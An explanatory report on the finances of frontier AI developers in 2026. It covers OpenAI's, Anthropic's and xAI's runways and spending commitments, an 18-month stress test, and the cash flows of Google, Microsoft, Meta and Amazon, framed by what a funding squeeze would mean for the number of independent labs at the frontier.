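# Which frontier AI developers would survive a funding squeeze, and what that would mean for safety

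## What a funding squeeze is and what it means to survive one

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. The work costs tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly for specialized chips, data centers and electricity. Google can pay for it with its advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than their customers pay them, and investors and lenders cover the difference.

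A funding squeeze is a period in which new money for AI becomes scarce or much more expensive. Some developers could carry on much as before, while others would have to shrink, find a buyer or close. Which developers survived would matter for safety, because they might be more or less careful than the companies that dropped out, and because anyone who wanted to negotiate limits on AI would have to deal with them.

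### How developers pay for frontier models

A developer earns revenue from subscriptions, usage fees and in some cases advertising. In early 2026, OpenAI relied mostly on consumers and Anthropic on businesses, according to Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026). If the costs of running the business exceed revenue, the company makes an operating loss. This loss can differ considerably from the cash the company uses up, because accountants spread the price of a chip over the years of its use, while the buyer usually pays at the start. Free cash flow avoids this problem because it is the cash that operations bring in minus capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A company with negative free cash flow has to cover the shortfall from its savings or with money from investors or lenders.

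A company can raise outside money by selling equity, meaning shares in the company. The buyers get part ownership, and the company doesn't have to repay them. In November 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering, added $26 billion, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). At that price the whole company was worth $1.5 trillion, so investors got about 7% of it in the two sales. At half the price, Anthropic would have had to sell roughly twice as many shares to raise the same amount. A company's valuation therefore matters much more when it needs to sell shares.

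The other way is debt. A company that issues a bond borrows a sum, pays interest on it and repays it on a fixed date. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns, and on a new bond it is roughly the interest rate the borrower has to offer. On $10 billion of debt, a rise in the rate from 5% to 7% adds $200 million a year in interest. Lenders like steady profits or solid assets behind a loan, which favors hyperscalers (the owners of very large cloud data centers, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) over young AI companies. Higher interest rates can also affect a lab that has no bonds of its own. If the firm that builds its data centers pays more to borrow, that firm will probably charge more rent or build less.

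Hyperscalers can also spend what their older businesses earn, without having to persuade outside investors. Some developers get computing power from their own investors. A chipmaker or cloud company buys shares in a lab, and the lab spends much of the money on the investor's chips or servers. The European Central Bank (ECB) warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge. It also means that in a squeeze, a supplier in trouble may cut its investment in the lab and the lab's computing power at the same time.

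### What does and does not count as a squeeze

The definition covers both how much new money is available and what it costs, and it applies whether or not share prices have crashed. People often confuse a squeeze with a stock market fall, a recession or a stall in AI progress. Each of these can cause a squeeze, but any of them can also happen without the others.

When a company's share price falls, its shareholders lose wealth, but the company loses no cash. Anthropic's first day of trading was an extreme example of how loosely share price and cash can be connected. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion before the price fell back to about $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). None of this changed the amount Anthropic had raised the evening before. A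 lower price hurts a company when it next wants to sell shares, or if lenders see the fall as a warning.

Borrowing can also become expensive while share prices are high. On October 6, 2026, the technology-heavy Nasdaq stock index closed at a record. The same day, The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reported that Meta had to offer lenders a yield of more than 7%, and riskier data center firms more than 9%. The US government was paying more than 5.3% to borrow for ten years, its highest rate since 2002. If Meta's bonds have a similar term, most of its yield reflected the general level of interest rates, and only about two percentage points reflected doubts about Meta or a glut of AI bonds.

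General interest rates had risen without a recession, at least in Europe. The euro area economy grew by 0.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), while long-term government borrowing costs reached two-decade highs. Energy prices had pushed up inflation, and central banks had tightened policy in response. A recession could even make borrowing cheaper for the strongest companies, because central banks usually cut rates during recessions.

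The link to AI progress is the weakest. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) described a scenario in which American developers faced a severe financial squeeze, with investors' doubts arising partly because language models had plateaued. Models then improved rapidly through 2026, but financing still became more expensive. Progress may have contributed to this, because companies that expect better models want more data centers and seek loans from the same lenders. The technology sector borrowed around $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from almost nothing in 2024, and an adviser quoted in The Straits Times estimated that AI accounted for a quarter of all corporate bond issuance. Goldman Sachs expected the borrowing to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027. A squeeze can therefore also happen when lenders are as willing to lend as before but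 companies want to borrow far more.

Debt ties these events together more closely than in a boom that companies paid for from profits. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports the ECB's concern that a change of mood could now spread losses beyond the stock market. When analysts describe how that might start, they most readily name the cloud company Oracle, which has $125 billion of debt and shrinking cash reserves.

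### Autumn 2026: a selective squeeze

The Nasdaq had fallen 7.8% from its record by October 30, and US indexes reached seven-month lows on November 19. Debt was still available but had become much more expensive. *The AI boom is running out of credit*, a commentary (Blakeley, 2026), reported that yields on the safest data center bonds had risen from below 5% at the start of the year to around 7%. It also cited a warning from bank analysts that issuing bonds gets much harder as yields approach 8%.

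Equity funding was less even. In September OpenAI began asking investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. In late October, after some investors reduced their commitments, it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and then the target to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one financial adviser said no wealthy client had shown interest. These details come from unnamed sources cited by the *Financial Times*.

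Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, nearly ten times as much, in the largest stock market debut on record. Its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, the same day as the seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Even so, its valuation fell short of the $2 trillion investors had earlier expected.

Investors may have preferred Anthropic to OpenAI, or they may have been holding some of the money OpenAI failed to raise for Anthropic's listing. The two companies draw on similar investors, which is why OpenAI had wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed. OpenAI's first cuts came about three weeks before Anthropic priced its shares, which fits either explanation. The episode does show that a squeeze can affect some developers more than others, even among capital-dependent labs, the frontier developers whose spending plans exceed what their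 own operations bring in.

A squeeze on one company can also make itself worse. Much as in a bank run, an investor who doubts that others will pay for next year's spending has a good reason to hold back this year, and each one who holds back gives the rest more reason to doubt. The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026) reports that investors' top worry about OpenAI was its valuation, followed by its ability to raise cash.

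### Solvent, independent, or still at the frontier

"Survival" can mean at least three things, and a company can manage one of them while failing at another.

A company is solvent if it can pay its debts as they fall due. Solvency matters to creditors, but it is a poor guide to whether a lab's research will continue. American bankruptcy law lets an insolvent company keep operating while a court reorganizes its debts, so the same people could keep training the same model. It also isn't always clear whether a lab is solvent. If a lab pays its cloud bill with money that the cloud company has just invested in it, the lab has met its obligations, but it can keep doing so only as long as the cloud company is willing to fund it.

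Staying independent means that no other company controls the developer's decisions. xAI, maker of the Grok models, is a difficult case. It stopped being a separate company in early 2026, when it merged into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, but its work continued with SpaceX's finances behind it and Musk still in charge. If a hyperscaler had bought it instead, the legal change would have been much the same, but the practical change would have been far larger, because two sets of decisions about how fast to go and how much to test would have become one. Conversely, a lab can keep its own board and shareholders and still depend on a single supplier for nearly all its computing power.

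Staying at the frontier means continuing to train models at or near the highest capability available. A company can stop doing this and remain solvent and independent. It might sell access to its existing models, build products on someone else's, or cut staff, raise prices and turn toward defense contracts, as Chatham House imagined American companies doing under pressure. Its creditors and most of its customers might hardly mind. Because the frontier moves, a lab can also fall behind without cutting anything, if it holds its spending steady while its rivals double theirs. There is no agreement on how many months behind a developer can be and still count as a frontier developer.

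The number of independent decision-makers still training frontier models matters most for safety, and bankruptcies are a poor guide to it. The frontier loses a developer without any bankruptcy if a lab stays in business but stops training frontier models and sells only older ones. When a lab does fail, its whole team might move to Microsoft, which would leave one fewer decision-maker but possibly just as much frontier research.

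### Runway, and why it misleads

Analysts often measure how exposed a company is by its runway, the time its cash would last at its current rate of net spending:

runway in months = cash ÷ net cash spent per month

Net cash spent is everything the company pays out, including capital expenditure, minus what its customers pay it. An imaginary lab with $60 billion in the bank that pays out $7 billion a month and takes in $4 billion uses up $3 billion a month, so its runway is 20 months. Runway doesn't apply to a company with positive free cash flow, since its cash is growing.

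The formula assumes that a lab will keep using cash at this month's rate. AI developers rarely do, and fixed commitments cause the largest error. Labs reserve computing power years ahead, often through take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses the service. Suppose the imaginary lab has signed one that adds $2 billion a month from the seventh month on. It uses $18 billion in the first six months and $5 billion a month after that, so its cash runs out after a little more than 14 months. Its current spending figures would not have shown this. The sums can be very large. In February 2026, Axios put OpenAI's long-term obligations at more than $1.4 trillion, about 70 times what the company was trying to raise that autumn.

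Commitments also take away the usual remedy. A lab that rents its computers month by month can respond to a squeeze by halving its training runs, and its runway lengthens at once. A lab with the same cash and the same spending under take-or-pay contracts saves very little by training less. It has to renegotiate, find someone to take over the capacity, or pay. (The supplier may well agree to renegotiate, if the alternative is a bankrupt customer.)

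The formula can also underestimate a runway. Fast-growing revenue can make a company's cash last much longer than the formula gives, and selling shares extends the runway immediately. But a lab has to raise money long before its runway ends, because investors bargain harder with a company that has three months of cash than with one that has eighteen.

### The companies

These are the developers whose finances matter most here:

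- Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, trains the Gemini models and earns most of its profit from advertising.
- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, trains models of its own and holds a large stake in OpenAI.
- Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, lives on advertising and trains its own models.
- Amazon runs an online store and the largest cloud business, trains its own models and has invested in Anthropic.
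- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models and has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026.
- xAI makes Grok and belongs to SpaceX, which went public in June 2026.
- Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba work in a system that mixes state investment, subsidies and private capital.

As a first approximation, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are rich in cash, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI depend on outside capital. The Chinese companies don't fit neatly into either group. On this view, the first four would survive a squeeze and the other three would be at risk.

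Hyperscalers were among the heaviest borrowers in the autumn of 2026, which already blurs that division somewhat. A company that borrows because its building plans exceed its income looks capital-dependent on a literal reading. But if the borrowing stops, a hyperscaler can postpone its next data centers and remain profitable, whereas a lab that loses its outside funding may be unable to pay for the work it is already doing. Anthropic is capital-dependent but has just collected more than $100 billion, so for a while it may have less to fear from a squeeze than the label suggests. The label may also overstate the risk to xAI, which is attached to a rocket business.

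The two groups are also financially linked. Microsoft and Amazon own parts of the labs and sell them computing power, and Axios judged that even the industry's fiercest rivals depend on one another's survival. A hyperscaler could get through a squeeze with its own cash intact and still lose some of its largest customers.

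## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: how long each could last without new money

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had such different results in the third quarter of 2026 that it is hard to justify grouping them together, as the first approximation does because all three need outside money to carry out their plans. OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic came close to breaking even. SpaceX, which owns xAI, made an operating profit but spent seven times that amount on new equipment and buildings.

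### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost 50% more than in the second and nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). New models, steep price cuts and a push into AI agents brought in more customers, and businesses now provide more than half of the revenue. The adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That excludes employees' stock compensation, which cost another $2.6 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the operating loss to about $13.5 billion, as reported in Kitson's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026). Anthropic's operating losses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 total about $12.3 billion, less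 than OpenAI lost in that one quarter.

A simple runway calculation makes this look alarming. A loss of $13.5 billion a quarter is $4.5 billion a month. Investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI on November 6, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, and up to $9 billion more may follow. At that rate of loss:

$11 billion ÷ $4.5 billion a month = 2.4 months

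$20 billion ÷ $4.5 billion a month = 4.4 months

The calculation doesn't show that OpenAI is a few months from running out of money, because it treats the operating loss as cash spent and leaves out the money OpenAI already had.

Paying employees in shares dilutes existing shareholders but uses no cash. Without that expense, the loss is $3.6 billion a month, and the two sums last 3.0 and 5.5 months. Depreciation, the part of an older chip's price that is counted as an expense this year, also adds to the loss without using cash. Other payments, such as a deposit on a future data center, use cash now but barely affect this quarter's loss. OpenAI doesn't publish a cash flow statement, so outsiders can't tell which effect is larger.

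OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance either, but its last big fundraising gives some idea. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. By the end of March the total was $122 billion. If all of it had arrived by then, and OpenAI's cash use matched its adjusted losses over the next two quarters, about $21 billion in all, it would have had $101 billion left at the end of September, plus anything it held before. With the new $11 billion, this would last 31 months at the third-quarter rate. But investors often pay such sums in installments. If only half the March money had arrived, OpenAI would have about $51 billion, including the new $11 billion, which would last 14 months.

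So OpenAI could last anywhere from about a year to two and a half years without new money. The 2.4 months measures only how long the newest money would last. OpenAI pitched the autumn round to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). That would fit a company with a comfortable balance, but it would also be the natural thing to tell investors whatever the balance.

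The size of OpenAI's spending commitments is as unclear as the size of its cash reserves. In February, the month of Axios' $1.4 trillion estimate, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. In July The Information, a technology news site, counted more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, a figure that Deutscher repeats. The totals may differ because they cover different periods, or because the larger one includes unenforceable plans. Kitson describes some of OpenAI's spending commitments as non-binding, and critics have questioned how reliable they are. Non-binding commitments worry suppliers but improve OpenAI's chances of survival, because it can drop them when money is short. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the total is binding, which matters more than the total itself.

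Even the smallest of these totals assumes very fast growth. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, $600 billion is $120 billion a year, three times OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. The company forecasts that revenue will rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Investors have some reason for caution about such numbers. In October OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. (Annualized revenue takes a recent short period, often a month, and scales it up to a year.)

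#### What OpenAI could cut or sell

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and fewer than 100 million of them pay. It could save computing power by limiting free use, but it would lose future subscribers and some of its advertising revenue, which in August was on course to reach $1 billion a year. It could reverse its price cuts, but those helped revive its growth. Training fewer or smaller models would probably save the most, but it would put OpenAI's place at the frontier at risk.

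Selling shares at a lower price looks like the least painful option. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, including the money they had just put in. In the autumn round, OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50% higher. To raise $20 billion, it would give up about 1.6% of the company at that valuation, or about 2.3% at the March one. Existing shareholders could easily bear the difference. Much of the trouble with the round may therefore be a dispute about price, and some analysts expect OpenAI to accept less than $1.25 trillion unless markets improve. But a lower price could add to the doubts described earlier, just before a listing.

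OpenAI's listing is now due in the first half of 2027. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Borrowing is difficult in the meantime because OpenAI has no official credit rating. Its largest backers in the autumn round were likely to be investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX. Dina reports that the deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region. A state that wants data centers may keep investing when ordinary investors stop, so OpenAI's position is somewhat stronger than the weak response from wealthy private clients suggests.

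### Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Growth slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Accounting differences exaggerate Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales through partners.

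The difference in losses is much larger than any accounting choice could explain. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The company blamed the loss on $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

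#### Why an $80.7 billion loss cost almost no cash

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the difference came from notes that convert into Anthropic shares (Almazora 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss*).

If investors lend a company $1 billion through notes that they can later exchange for a fixed number of shares, and the shares triple in value, the notes are worth about $3 billion. The company may have to record the $2 billion increase as a loss, but it never pays that money out. Instead, the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company once the investors take their shares. Anthropic's huge net loss thus resulted from its rising valuation, and a fall in its valuation would have produced a gain.

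Anthropic's cash figures confirm that its net loss is a poor guide to whether it would survive. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, before capital expenditure. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could draw on another $14.8 billion of credit, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026).

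On November 17, two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic still planned to offer 825 million of them at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand allowed it to offer more shares, at $83 each. The banks that handled the sale also used their option to buy an extra 147 million shares, which raised the total above the $81.3 billion first announced. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds at about $91.6 billion before fees. Seven technology firms bought the shares in the $26 billion private placement: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

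Anthropic's September balance plus the $117.6 billion from the two sales comes to about $250 billion, not counting fees or anything the company has earned or spent since. If its costs stayed at their third-quarter rate, this would cover them for about four years with no revenue. No other capital-dependent lab is known to have a comparable reserve. But Anthropic's costs won't stay at that rate, because it has already signed contracts for far more computing power.

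#### What Anthropic owes

In September, Anthropic's draft prospectus (the document a company must give investors before it sells shares) listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending with six partners over about a decade. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that about 80% of this (roughly $414 billion) is spending that Anthropic either can't cancel or must pay however little it uses. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and a set of equipment leases tied to the chip designer Broadcom together account for about the same amount.

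The average of $52 billion a year for computing power was more than Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of about $46 billion. If growth had stopped there, computing power alone would have cost more than the company's entire revenue. By the third quarter, annualized revenue had reached $68 billion and the average looked affordable.

But the total had also grown. The public prospectus in late October listed $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with leased chips included, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). An amendment in early November put the total at $895.4 billion. The next one, on November 10, put it at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

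These figures are consistent with one another. The September total covered six partners and about ten years. The November totals cover all purchase and lease obligations, run to 2045 and include contracts that Anthropic signed after the end of September. Some existing deals also grew, including the commitment to Google, which rose from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $121.3 billion in early November. Even the largest total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

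Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects the total to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves $380.9 billion for the final three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would roughly cover the first year's payments, but no other costs. From late 2027, it would fall short of the payments alone by about $49 billion a year. Anthropic therefore needs revenue to roughly double within a year or two, though it doesn't need the growth of early 2026 to continue.

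Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it could still pay for them if demand disappointed. If Anthropic has kept to this, its own forecasts give it about a 90% chance of growing faster than it has planned for. This is reassuring only if the forecasts are sound, and forecasts based on a boom would tend to miss a shock that slowed the whole industry.

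#### Customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to paying its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to paying it. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had around $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 15% of what it has to pay suppliers in the year from October. It has been offering discounts to customers who accept fixed minimum payments over several years.

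Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two unnamed customers. That share may well have fallen since, because revenue has grown so much. By September, about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, and more than 1,900 had spent over $1 million. A broad customer base protects Anthropic if one company switches to a rival, but it helps less in a general squeeze, when many customers would be cutting budgets at the same time.

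#### The doubt about Anthropic's credit

Lenders have been more cautious about Anthropic than shareholders have. Rating agencies divide debt into investment grade and "junk", and many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no junk. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports that KBRA, a smaller agency, gave Anthropic BB+, the highest junk grade, in June. KBRA had to estimate free cash flow from assumptions because Anthropic hadn't supplied the figure.

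The investment firm Blackstone had been telling its partners to expect an investment-grade rating for Anthropic by the end of the year, but by late October it expected a junk rating instead, according to 中财网's *黑石：Anthropic在IPO后或只能获得“垃圾”评级* (2026). None of the three big agencies, Fitch, Moody's and S&P, had yet rated the company. Investment managers still expected a junk rating after the listing, despite the new cash, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

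Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June. Separate companies borrow money to buy chips, which they lease to Anthropic. In one such deal, worth $63 billion, Broadcom guaranteed more than $42 billion of the loans. Another $18 billion was riskier because repayment depended on Anthropic's lease payments. Blackstone funds bought half of this riskier part at a yield above 10%, while the riskier part of a similar deal a few months earlier had yielded about 8.5%. General interest rates may explain some of the increase, but the increase is the clearest sign that a squeeze has reached Anthropic, at least in the debt market. If the loans stopped, Anthropic would have to spend its own cash on chips it had expected to lease.

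#### What Anthropic could cut

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. Doing less research could make it very profitable if not for its take-or-pay contracts, which charge for computing whether or not it is used and would leave little of the saving. Anthropic would also give up its place at the frontier. The easiest spending to cut is on computing power it rents at short notice ($5.0 billion in the third quarter), and much of this money may go to the owner of xAI.

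### xAI: developer or landlord

xAI's finances are now part of SpaceX's. In the third quarter SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion and an operating profit of $2.79 billion, its first as a public company, according to Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026). The AI division brought in $7.56 billion, almost three times as much as in the second quarter. The division that runs Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, earned $2.37 billion of operating profit on $5.25 billion of revenue.

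Starlink's profit couldn't pay for the AI division's building plans. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that the quarter's AI capital expenditure was about seven times Starlink's operating profit. Analysts expect SpaceX's total capital expenditure to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX therefore depends on new capital, but like a hyperscaler, it can postpone most new building and keep its existing businesses running.

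Much of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from leasing computing capacity to two of xAI's competitors, Anthropic and Google. The Anthropic contract is worth $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors. If Anthropic paid the full amount for the third quarter, its rent came to $3.75 billion, half of the AI division's revenue. Advertising brought in another $0.5 billion. That leaves at most $3.3 billion for everything else, including Google's rent, Grok, and the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX bought this year, so Grok's revenue must be well below the division's total.

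SpaceX would very probably survive a squeeze, but it is less clear whether it would keep training frontier models. It can use each chip to train Grok or rent it out to another lab. Renting is attractive when cash is short because the income arrives every month, while a new version of Grok might not find customers. SpaceX could end up mainly renting chips to other labs without announcing that it had left the frontier, and it might keep releasing new versions of Grok that are each a little further behind.

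A severe squeeze could have the opposite effect. If Anthropic and Google ended their leases, SpaceX would have a great deal of computing power and no one renting it. Training Grok might then be the cheapest use for it, since SpaceX would already have paid for the chips. The outcome would depend mostly on Musk, who has shown no sign of wanting to leave AI development to others. Financial pressure alone would probably push xAI out of AI development only if SpaceX could rent out almost all of its computing power.

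The 90-day clause also lets SpaceX take capacity back from Anthropic. SpaceX could do so if it wanted the chips for Grok or found a tenant who would pay more. Anthropic would then have to replace the computing power at short notice, which is expensive, as its third-quarter results show.

### One stress test for all three

A common test makes the comparison more concrete. It assumes that none of the companies can raise new capital for the 18 months from October 2026 to March 2028, apart from the money that OpenAI and Anthropic received in November. Further investments that Amazon and Google have promised Anthropic don't arrive. The other assumptions are these:

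- Revenue growth halves in dollar terms. Each quarter adds half as much revenue as the third quarter of 2026 did: $1.65 billion for OpenAI, $2.7 billion for Anthropic and $2.5 billion for SpaceX's AI division. (Halving the percentage rate would be a weak test, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would still more than triple.)
- OpenAI's cash use equals its adjusted operating loss. In one version it freezes its costs at the third-quarter level of $20.9 billion. In the other, costs keep rising by $4.1 billion a quarter, as they did between the second and third quarters.
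- Anthropic pays its commitments on schedule. It also spends $5 billion a quarter on short-term computing and $5 billion on everything else, about twice what its other costs were in the first half of 2026.
- SpaceX's costs and its other revenue stay the same, and its operating profit is all available for building. In one version it builds at the third-quarter rate of $19.6 billion a quarter, and in the other at half that rate.

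| Company | Shortfall over 18 months | Money to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, costs frozen | $31 billion | Perhaps $51 billion to $112 billion |
| OpenAI, costs still rising | $117 billion | Perhaps $51 billion to $112 billion |
| Anthropic | $31 billion | About $250 billion |
| SpaceX, building at the current rate | $48 billion | What is left of the $75 billion it raised in June, and any other cash |
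| SpaceX, building at half the rate | None | Not needed |

Anthropic passes easily. Even with no revenue growth, it could cover the shortfall of about $88 billion and have more than $160 billion left. If revenue stayed flat after March 2028 while the payments continued, the remaining money would run out around the start of 2030, or sooner if prices fell or customers left. Anthropic is therefore much better protected against a year or two without investors than against several years of disappointing demand.

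OpenAI passes the test if it can freeze its costs. If they keep rising, its money runs out in July 2027 on the lower estimate of its cash and in March 2028 on the higher one. July 2027 would be soon after the planned listing, which this test assumes will raise nothing. Freezing costs for 18 months would be difficult if OpenAI has binding contracts for new data centers opening in that period. It would also mean working with roughly today's computing power while Google and Anthropic used more each quarter. More efficient methods might keep OpenAI close to the frontier, but it would have to improve them faster than its rivals did.

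SpaceX passes because it can build less. Its figures are the roughest. They leave out depreciation, and adding it back would increase the available cash, but they also assume that new revenue brings no new costs, which is too generous. They further assume that AI revenue keeps growing in a squeeze, although the growth came largely from new rental contracts. With no growth, the shortfall would be about $101 billion at the current rate of building and about $42 billion at half that rate.

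The test also ignores the companies' dealings with each other. If Anthropic gave notice on its SpaceX lease at the start, it would save almost $19 billion over the 18 months. Unless SpaceX found another tenant, SpaceX's shortfall at its current rate of building would grow by the same amount, to about $67 billion. A developer that would otherwise pass the test might therefore fail because another developer cut its spending.

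## Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon: whether they could and would keep paying

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon made a combined operating profit of almost $128 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These profits are the main reason to expect they could keep working at the frontier through a funding squeeze. But data centers now cost so much that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon spend more cash than their businesses bring in. A profitable company can also decide that frontier models aren't worth the money.

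### Cash coming in and going out

| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | About $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |
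| Microsoft | April to June 2026 | At most $60.6 billion | $41.0 billion | $19.6 billion |

Microsoft's cash from operations is an upper limit because it counts some leased equipment as capital expenditure before paying for it.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, but its capital expenditure more than doubled. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row. Part of the shortfall may be temporary, because tax payments, unpaid customer bills, growing inventory and similar items used up $17.4 billion. Without them, free cash flow would have been about positive $8.4 billion. But some of this demand for cash probably comes with the AI business, since Alphabet now sells its own AI chips to other companies, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion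 in nine months.

Alphabet covered the gap with outside money. In June, it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, more than the $80 billion it had announced. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway supplied $10 billion of this, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). At Alphabet's share price in late October, $84.8 billion was between 3% and 4% of the company, so Alphabet could raise a similar sum at half that price without giving up a large share of the company. In the third quarter, it issued $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares, and bought back no stock.

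Amazon's operations generated 29% more cash than in the previous 12 months, but its AI spending more than used up the increase. Free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). The company still expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The $220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites as well as data centers (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

Meta's shortfall was small, but a year earlier it had $10.6 billion left over. It plans to create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

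Microsoft is in the best position to keep paying. Its capital expenditure for the September quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026). Its cash flow again beat expectations, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a "widening financial divide" between the biggest AI spenders. Microsoft could also easily save money by cutting dividends and share repurchases, which totaled $10.2 billion that quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1*.

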